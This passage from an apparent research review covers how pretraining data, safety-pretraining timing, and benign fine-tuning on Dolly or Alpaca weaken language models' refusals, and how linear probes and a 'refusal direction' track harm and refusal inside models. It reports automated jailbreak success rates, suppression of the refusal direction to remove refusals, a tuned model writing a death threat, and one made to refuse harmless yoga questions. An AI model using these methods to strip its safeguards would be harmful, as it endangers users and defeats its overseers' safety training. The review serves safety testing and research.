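| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but each of these methods made it the less toxic of the two. With steering, the benefit was largest at about 10% 4chan text and then shrank, though Li and colleagues warn that other models may need a different amount. Strong steering also made the model with 4chan text considerably worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss per token from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the other model.

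The added toxic text helped instruction tuning the least. After instruction tuning, the models with and without this text in their pretraining data differed by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 points after preference training. This makes sense if the benefit comes from recognising toxicity, which helps a model learn from comparisons between answers but matters less when the model only has answers to copy.

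The "clean" models were also trained on some toxic text. C4 is one of the three collections in which Mendu and colleagues found at least 2.1% of pages to be toxic. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, and doesn't show what would happen if developers could remove all of it.

Most of the study measured toxicity, but one test came closer to measuring compliance. The researchers ran an automated attack on 200 harmful requests and counted how often it got a harmful answer. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the model trained with no 4chan text and 82% against the model trained with 10%. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The lower rate for the model trained with 4chan text could easily be due to chance, since the test used only 200 requests.

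### When safety text enters pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to the safety pretraining work by several of the same researchers, using the same rewritten texts and refusal dialogues. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model started on safe text only, and they introduced the safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. They call the last case 100% because the model saw only safe text throughout.

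They also compared two ways of generating text. The ordinary method picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. The other, SafeBeam, develops several possible continuations at once and drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the warning marker from pretraining.

Before any tuning, the models completed the beginnings of harmful texts. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. With SafeBeam, starting the safety material at the beginning of training worked best because it gave the model the most practice at linking the marker with harmful text.

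The order was similar after instruction tuning that included refusals. Under ordinary sampling, the models that received the safety material partway through pretraining were the safest. They also resisted automated attacks best when they used SafeBeam, but under ordinary sampling the starting point made little difference to how well models resisted these attacks.

The clearest differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% gave the strongest protection, and starting at 0% also did well. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best. A developer choosing a starting point therefore needs to know how the finished model will generate text and whether users are likely to fine-tune it again.

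Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts first, so that it can relate the safety material to what it already knows. Introducing safety material later also reduces the total amount, but they found that more of it didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount can't explain all the results.

The gains in safety did not reduce general ability or ordinary helpfulness. Models that received the safety material early answered slightly more harmless requests under ordinary sampling. They also did better on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model that received the material from the start of pretraining answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained on safe text alone. The model trained on safe text alone was also more likely to continue a harmful text, even though it had apparently learned fewer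 facts.

The model trained on safe text alone could have done poorly because it had no refusals to learn from, or because its training data didn't cover harmful subjects at all. All the other models in this comparison were trained on both refusals and rewritten text, so its poor result doesn't support keeping raw harmful text in the data. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a model trained on the original web text, harmful parts included. The earlier study included such a model and found the five-point difference after mathematics tuning.

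### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether to filter, but they measured different things in models at different stages of training.

| Study | Parameters | Change to pretraining text | Measured | Tuning before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Removed dual-use biology | Knowledge | No separate instruction tuning |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Removed or rewrote harmful text, added refusals | Compliance | None, or instruction tuning with refusals, then mathematics |
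| Li and colleagues | About 1 billion | Added 4chan posts | Mostly toxicity | None, instruction tuning or preference training |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Added rewritten text and refusals at different times | Compliance | None, or instruction tuning with refusals, then mathematics |

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation that distinguishes knowledge from what they call propensities, such as writing abusively or trying to comply with a harmful request. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, and a model can't easily work them out from anything else, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Agreeing to a request takes no special facts, so a model can learn to do it from any text in which someone asks for something and gets it, including every harmless demonstration in a helpful-only dataset.

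They tested this idea on two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from the safety pretraining study, one pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply than the unfiltered one. After both models were trained on harmful answers, the filtered one was only slightly better at continuing to refuse. Filtering gave little lasting protection against complying in these models, in contrast to its effect on biology knowledge.

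The explanation fits the results, but no study measured both knowledge and compliance in the same model. The knowledge result comes from models about four times as large as those in the compliance tests. O'Brien and colleagues also caution against assuming that findings from the smaller models apply to leading models. Fulfilling most harmful requests takes both knowledge and willingness, in different proportions. An insult takes hardly any knowledge, a scam takes some, and a biological weapon takes a great deal. Filtering should therefore help most with the requests that need the most expertise, which are also among the most dangerous.

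Whether harmful text in the pretraining data helps a model seems to depend on how later training uses it. The tuned models tested for compliance had all been through instruction tuning with refusals, which can make use of a model's ability to recognise harm. The model that An and colleagues trained on answers alone could hardly have refused harmful requests in particular without some idea of harm from pretraining.

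Helpful-only tuning contains no refusals, so it doesn't directly train a model to act on that idea. The model can still use the knowledge and the style, and it is trained to answer. Filtering might then look better than it did in these experiments, because there would be less benefit to lose. Testing this would require tuning models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data on the same harmless demonstrations, then comparing both their willingness to help and the quality of their help, which none of these four studies did.

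## When a safety-trained model is tuned again on ordinary answers

Most developers start with an assistant that already refuses harmful requests, not a base model, and train it further on their own material, such as a company's past replies to customers. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning when the material contains nothing harmful. It often makes the model refuse less, though how much less depends on the data, the training settings and chance.

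A safety-trained model already responds to nearly every request, with an answer or a refusal, so further tuning can hardly make it respond more often. If it complies with more harmful requests after tuning, the main reason must be that it refuses less. The results are easier to interpret in this respect than comparisons with a base model, where compliance can rise because the tuned model responds more often or because it refuses less.

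### Alpaca and Dolly in 2023

Later studies of benign fine-tuning build on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They used two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, a Stanford dataset whose answers came from an older OpenAI model. Each model went through the data once.

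The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of replies with a score of 5.

| Model | Tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

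Tuning Llama on Alpaca raised the number of harmful replies from 1 to 53 out of 330. The same model's starting rate differs slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The researchers used each dataset's prompt both before and after tuning. They counted only replies that got the worst score, so the table leaves out replies that gave only some of the help requested.

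They had followed Meta's recommended settings for Llama. Safety generally fell more with smaller batches and with a higher learning rate, which makes each update change the parameters more. Further passes through the data did not always reduce safety more, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety fell most.

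Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against training for harmlessness. They didn't test either explanation.

Both models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 tuned models and found a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 percentage points for both the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 harmless examples from either dataset were enough to weaken refusals.

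### Repeating the same training

Fraser and colleagues studied how much such results vary by chance. They tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions. Both datasets had 14,624 examples, so each model got the same amount of training from either one. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They tested every model on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench after each of five passes through the data.

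Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. With more passes, it either kept rising or stayed at the higher level. The largest difference between seeds appeared after four passes on Dolly, when two Llama models trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

The seed may not account for all of that gap, because the models were also choosing their words partly at random. Temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, was 0.7 in the tests that produced the 73% and 82%. At 0, a model always picks the most probable token. When the researchers retested a single model at 0.7, its score also changed between tests, and tuned models generally varied more than the originals.

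On average, the Llama models complied more at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped a lot, so a researcher with only one tuned model could have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature.

These models may have been base models before tuning. The paper describes them as instruction-tuned, but its links name versions without the word "Instruct", which Meta and Mistral use to label their assistants. If they were base models, part of the rise came from models that had only just learned to respond. The study would then be close to a direct test of base models before and after tuning on hand-written answers, which otherwise seems to be missing.

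Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service. The tuned model complied with harmful requests less often than the original. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, which did log a check against the usage policies before each model became available. Even so, after tuning on Dolly, the model wrote a death threat against someone for voting. The researchers had seen nothing like that from the original model.

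### Training a model on its own answers

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals simply by changing the model's parameters, whatever the data contain. To test this, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers, again with five seeds.

This did far less damage than training on the datasets' answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after the first pass and slightly less safe than the original by the end. The training process was nearly the same, so most of the damage must have come from the content or style of the datasets' answers.

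There is a mathematical reason to expect a model's own answers to change it little. For a given request, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*. Training on *y* moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log *p*(*y*), the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. If the answers are random samples from the model, the average direction is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇ *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇ 1 = 0,

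because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Each sampled answer still moves the parameters a little, but on average the movements cancel out. Answers from another source push the model consistently towards their own content and style.

The cancellation is exact only at the start. After some updates, the model is no longer the one that produced the answers, and repeated passes over the same sample teach it that sample's quirks. This is consistent with the small loss of safety in later passes. Keeping only the best answers also breaks the cancellation, because the model learns from a selected part of its output.

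The doubt about the starting models matters here too, because a base model's own answers would include a lot of rambling, and a model trained on them would probably keep rambling. Its compliance would then stay low for reasons unrelated to refusal. The control is therefore more convincing alongside similar results from models that were definitely safety-trained.

### Human authorship or distance from the model

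Fraser and colleagues describe the comparison as self-generated versus human-written answers. That is accurate for Dolly, but a model wrote Alpaca's answers, and tuning on them also weakened safety, so human authorship can't be necessary for the effect. The answers in both datasets differ from what the model being tuned would have generated.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this point in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They showed the model each answer in the dataset as a reference, asked it to write its own, and compared tuning on the original answers with tuning on the rewritten ones. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that they counted as safe, which was 99.8% before tuning.

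| Dataset | Main source of the answers | Original answers | Model's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 81.7% | 96.4% |
| LIMA | People | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| OpenHermes | Mostly GPT-4 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

Rewriting prevented about half to four fifths of the loss, whether people or models had written the original answers. It also preserved more of the model's ordinary helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time before tuning, 22% after tuning on the original Dolly answers, and 62% after tuning on the rewritten ones.

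The two human-written datasets did the most damage, which might mean that people's answers usually differ more from a chatbot's than another chatbot's do. But the datasets also contain different questions, and the researchers used ten times as many examples from OpenHermes as from Alpaca. Isolating the effect of authorship would require comparing people's and another model's answers to the same questions, matched for the probability the tuned model assigns them, which none of these studies did.

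The safety scores also come from a search for refusal phrases. A model tuned on its own wording is likely to keep using those phrases, whereas one tuned on Dolly may refuse in words that the search misses. Some of the apparent benefit of rewriting could therefore come from the scoring.

Newer studies support the idea of distance but show it is incomplete. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how much worse they became at others, including two safety tests. The training answers came either from a larger Llama model or from the starting model, with wrong answers removed. The table shows the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models.

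| Model | Task trained on | Larger model's answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 29.5 | 19.5 |

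Training on the models' own answers did less damage in three cases and slightly more in the other three. The clearest gain came from training on instructions, the task closest to Dolly and Alpaca. These averages combine safety with skills such as mathematics, so they don't show how refusal alone changed.

In tests with Qwen models, Chen and colleagues got better results by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass. The model forgot little or nothing, as the mathematics would suggest, because the answers stayed close to what it would currently say. However, the distance a model moved in training correlated only moderately with how much it forgot (0.52 across the six cases and three training methods).

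A mismatch between the training answers and a model's own output can also cause problems when developers add safety training. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that training on safety demonstrations from people or other models can weaken a model's reasoning. Training on the model's own current output gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, especially in smaller models. Training on answers from other sources therefore seems to disturb what a model has already learned, which can include refusing harmful requests.

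A model's own output isn't always safe training material. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that some forms of repeated self-training raised harmful compliance, although randomly generated harmless prompts did not.

### Open-ended requests and fixed answers

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safety training much more than others. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) distinguish open-ended instruction data, such as Dolly and Alpaca, from tasks whose answers a program can mark. They tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets of these markable tasks, including true-or-false questions, multiple choice, sentence completion and school mathematics, with about 5,000 to 100,000 examples in each.

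Before tuning, the model complied with none of the requests in one harmful set and 19% of those in another. Eiras and colleagues concluded that developers who tune on such tasks in the usual format are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Some of these datasets were far larger than Dolly, so the amount of training can't be the reason open-ended data is more damaging.

One likely reason is that open-ended demonstrations teach a model a general habit of answering. Tuning on multiple-choice questions only teaches it to pick an option, which does little to prepare it to explain how to commit fraud. A model tuned this way may still refuse a harmful request, or it may reply with a meaningless letter. Both replies would count as safe, though only the first is a refusal.

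Most of the exceptions involve mathematics. Maini and colleagues' models, for example, complied with harmful requests far more often after tuning on school mathematics. Cao and colleagues found little change in most models after tuning on mathematics, but a rise of 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. The final number in such datasets is fixed, but the worked solution before it is ordinary prose whose style can differ from the model's own.

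How replies were scored may explain another exception. In Yang and colleagues' tests, tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on school mathematics lowered the share of safe replies from 99.8% to 82.1%, about as much as tuning on Dolly did. A search for refusal phrases would count a reply that was just an irrelevant calculation as unsafe, whereas Eiras and colleagues used a classifier that checked whether the reply was harmful.

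### Format, identity and role-play

The style of the answers can also matter when the subject stays the same. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that pretrained models on 4chan posts) tuned three safety-trained models on harmless data about Singapore, medicine, Python programming and science. The Singapore dataset did little damage to the models' safety, and its answers had headings and neat lists, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the other datasets' answers in that format without changing the meaning. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to 5,000 harmful questions.

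| Tuning data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Singapore | 4.1% | 21.7% | 4.4% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| Medicine, reformatted | 4.5% | 37.7% | 6.3% |
| Python | 4.3% | 29.8% | 3.2% |
| Python, reformatted | 2.7% | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Science | 3.7% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| Science, reformatted | 1.5% | 12.2% | 5.3% |

Reformatting lowered the unsafe share in eight of nine cases, by amounts ranging from 34 points for Mistral on science to less than one for Qwen2 on the same data. The model mattered as much as the dataset. Mistral became less safe on all four original datasets, while Llama 3 became clearly less safe only on medicine.

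Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the list format. However, the rewriting also put the answers into a safety-trained chatbot's prose, which probably brought them closer to what the tuned models would have said. If so, the experiment was partly another test of distance. For Llama 3, a closely related model did the rewriting. The change in prose would also help explain why the result conflicts with a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson, which, as Fraser and colleagues summarise it, linked lists and mathematical formats to greater damage.

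Statements of identity had a larger effect in one model, Llama 3. GPT-4 had written the Singapore answers, and thousands of them contained phrases such as "as an AI", often to warn that the information might be out of date. When the researchers tuned Llama 3 on a plainer version of the answers that kept these statements, 3.1% of its replies to harmful questions were unsafe. Without the statements, 39.3% were unsafe. Removing them raised the share from 24.0% to 38.0% for Mistral and only from 4.3% to 5.8% for Qwen2.

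These statements may help because chatbots often use the same words when they refuse, so training on them also preserves some of the model's tendency to refuse. People writing as themselves have no reason to call themselves an AI, which could be one way hand-written answers weaken refusal. Removing such phrases during data cleaning, as the OpenAssistant project did, can have the same effect.

The third factor was role-play, where the prompt tells the model to act as, for example, a medical professional or a tour guide. Its effects were inconsistent. Adding a tour guide role to the Singapore data without identity statements raised Llama 3's share of unsafe answers from 39.3% to 64.2%, but lowered Mistral's from 38.0% to 32.8%. Removing the medical role from the medicine data changed little. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a role is harmless or that removing one will restore refusals.

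Leaving out the examples whose updates conflict most with safety training may not be enough either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes a model that complied with no harmful requests before tuning on harmless data and 83% of them afterwards. Leaving those examples out reduced the figure to 54%.

### What a developer should test

The starting model's safety record does not carry over to the tuned version. The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) recommends warning customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. It gives the example of a school app whose makers tune a safe model without realising that they have weakened its safeguards. They would have no reason to put harmful requests in their training data or their ordinary tests.

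The developer should test the model before and after the new tuning on the same harmful requests, with the system prompt and temperature that users will get. If users can change the temperature, the test should cover the range available to them. It should also include harmless requests, to check whether the model refuses those too.

Developers can reduce the damage to safety by changing the tuning data. They can have the starting model rewrite the answers, check that the rewrites are still correct, and mix in some refusals. Li and colleagues also recommend structured answers, but advise against having the model say too often that it is an AI, since this makes replies tedious. None of these measures worked equally well for every model, so the tuned model still needs testing.

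The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. A company that wants to release one model needs to test that model, several times if its replies vary. Results from other seeds don't show whether that model is safe. A claim that a dataset or training method is safe covers models that nobody has trained yet, so it needs several seeds.

Fraser and colleagues' widest gap gives a rough idea of how many seeds are needed. It was 9 points among five models, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 10 points with three seeds, 5 points with five seeds and 3 points with ten. Five seeds are therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting an effect as large as the 22-point median for Alpaca and Dolly, but too few to show that one method is 2 points safer than another.

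Some models vary more than this. Cao and colleagues found that results from three seeds for the same model and dataset typically differed by 5 points, but in one case by 26. A developer who sees a wide spread should run more seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. Cost is often not a good reason to run a small model only once. Tuning GPT-4o-mini on Dolly cost Fraser and colleagues about $38, so five runs would have cost about $190.

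Two judges of different kinds are a sensible minimum, with a person reading the replies on which they disagree. When compliance jumps by 20 points, the choice between two good judges may matter little. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7% of replies from models tuned with LoRA, but on only 93.3% after full fine-tuning. A few disputed replies can change a conclusion about small differences or very low rates, so for such claims the developer should also have people check a sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

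A model that refuses all 440 requests in a test may still comply with some harmful requests in use. If the test requests are a random sample of those it will receive, its true compliance rate could be as high as 0.7% at 95% confidence, or about 7,000 harmful replies per million harmful requests.

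## What changes inside the model

When a safety-trained model starts helping with fraud after harmless tuning, it may have lost the ability to distinguish fraud from ordinary requests, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers examine the numbers a model computes before it answers. In the largest study so far, a signal of harm in the request remained after tuning in all 138 models, while a related signal, measured just before the answer, shrank in those that refused less. This suggests that the models still detect harm, but nobody has yet shown that the shrinkage causes them to comply.

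### What a linear probe measures

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its internal state at that token, and updates the list layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from one of these states. It multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

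score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

Researchers choose the weights and the constant *b* so that requests they have labelled harmful score high and harmless ones score low. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the score measures how far along that direction a state lies.

A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can stay at 1 even if tuning lowers every harmful request's score, as long as every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one. A monitor with a fixed threshold could then miss many harmful requests.

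A successful probe shows that a state contains information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses this information or that the information is about harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were usually over 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections but failed badly on others. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. On familiar collections, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, so a probe could do well there by detecting wording rather than harm.

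The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. A Llama probe correctly labelled only 21% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96%. The probe had learned the usual phrasing of requests in the harmful collection.

The model may still recognise harm despite these failures, because a probe may miss a real signal of harm if phrasing alone is enough to get the labels right. But a near-perfect score on a familiar collection is weak evidence that the model recognises harm unless other tests support it.

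### The end of the request and the end of the template

The model's internal state at a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the model first has the whole request to work with at the request's last token. The chat template then adds its markers, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the state at the last marker. In Llama 3.1's template, that marker is a line break.

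Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that chat models refused far less when the markers after the request were missing. This led them to compare a model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last token of the template. Harmful requests that the model had accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first position and other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that it had refused showed the opposite pattern. The state at the end of the request seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and the state at the end of the template seemed to reflect whether the model would refuse it.

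Earlier work focused on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal state at a template token across harmful requests and subtracted the same average for harmless ones. Suppressing the resulting "refusal direction" made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous.

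This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and its behaviour changed too. But a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing because of a safety policy or because the model lacks an ability. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a shared core.

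Zhao and colleagues argue that the refusal direction differs from the model's representation of harm. They calculated a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to their conference slides, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. Adding either one to the internal state made models refuse harmless requests.

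To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A commenter on the researchers' post about the work asked whether "No" counted as a refusal here. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly produces words that express refusal, and that these words depend on the context. If so, the refusal direction would favour "No" whether or not the model represented the request as harmful.

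The same test is more convincing with a harmful request. When asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, a model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have strengthened the original answer.

### Refusal in the first few words

The end of the template matters so much because the first words of an answer can determine the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to two base models and began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma 7B. Base models have learned from ordinary text that a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

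Safety training can therefore achieve a lot by changing only how answers begin. To check whether it does, the researchers took harmful answers and compared the next-token predictions of chat models and their base models at every position. They measured the difference as

*D* = Σ *P*(*t*) log [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)],

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to token *t*. *D* is 0 when the models agree. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

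Hand-written demonstrations may teach a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write answers that begin giving harmful instructions and then refuse. A model trained on human-written refusals gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

Later training methods can affect tokens further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training order that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppressed unsafe wording 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. A model's internal signals of harm can also remain available during an answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the template's assistant markers partway through a harmful answer reveals a clearer signal of harm than the words of the answer do.

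### The same probes before and after tuning

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues combined these ideas in a large test of benign fine-tuning. They tuned eight safety-trained chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including one that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They tuned each model separately on five datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, a set of coding instructions, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Using LoRA, 1,600 examples and three random seeds for each combination, they produced 120 tuned models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the chat models on the three instruction datasets, which added another 18.

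The researchers fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its tuned versions. This tests whether information about harm is still there in its old form. A new probe fitted to a tuned model could detect that information even if tuning had rearranged it.

Almost all the original models' probes ranked the test requests perfectly or nearly so, which left AUROC little room to show a difference. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the two groups:

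*d*′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores.

Retention is *d*′ after tuning divided by *d*′ before tuning, so it is 1 if the separation is unchanged. Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, as it had in 84 of the 138 models.

At the last token of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every tuned model, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 92% of the harmful requests after tuning on coding instructions. At the last token of the template, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models whose refusal had held.

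The scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had not moved. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.41, close to the median of 0.38. With the original threshold, the probe at this position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the request, but it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly.

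Three requests to Llama 3.1 8B show how this can happen. On the scale below, 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Each cell gives the value before and after tuning on Alpaca.

| Request | End of request | End of template | Reply after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses from websites | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.01 | Complied |
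| How to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23, 1.37 | 0.97, 0.99 | Refused |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.30 | Advised against it |

The last request moved most of the way towards the harmless average, but the model still refused it. The signal at the end of the template therefore indicates a tendency to refuse, with no sharp cut-off between refusing and complying.

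Across all 138 models, harmful compliance tended to rise more in those that retained less of the separation at the end of the template (rank correlation −0.87, where −1 is an exactly reversed order). Retention at the end of the request had no clear relation to the rise (0.16). However, the same retention at the end of the template can go with different rises in compliance in different models. Some versions of Gemma 3 12B retained less than half of the separation although their compliance rose by at most 8 points, while Qwen3 32B retained more than half even though its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points.

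### Checks on the result

The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Dolly and Alpaca. Wang and colleagues had used the same four datasets to show that probes can learn phrasing, so Cao and colleagues tried other probes and requests. The table gives median retention.

| Test | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
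|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted after tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for length, not harm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe recovered some of the lost separation at the end of the template, so tuning had partly rearranged the information there and partly reduced it. The signal from the length probe also fell, which shows that tuning disturbs this position in general. But general disturbance can't explain the whole pattern, because the harm signal fell more than the length signal where refusal weakened and less than the length signal where refusal held.

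XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording, so it is the best check of whether phrasing explains the results. The signal at the request was present on XSTest too, but the contrast at the end of the template was much smaller.

The results were also weaker when the task was to tell harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench apart from ordinary ones from No Robots and OpenAssistant. Before tuning, AUROC at the request was already only 0.83 to 0.96. With its original threshold, the probe there caught 27% to 51% of these unfamiliar harmful requests. Where refusal weakened, retention fell to 0.84. These results suggest that the models kept most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and that the near-perfect figures partly reflect the choice of collections.

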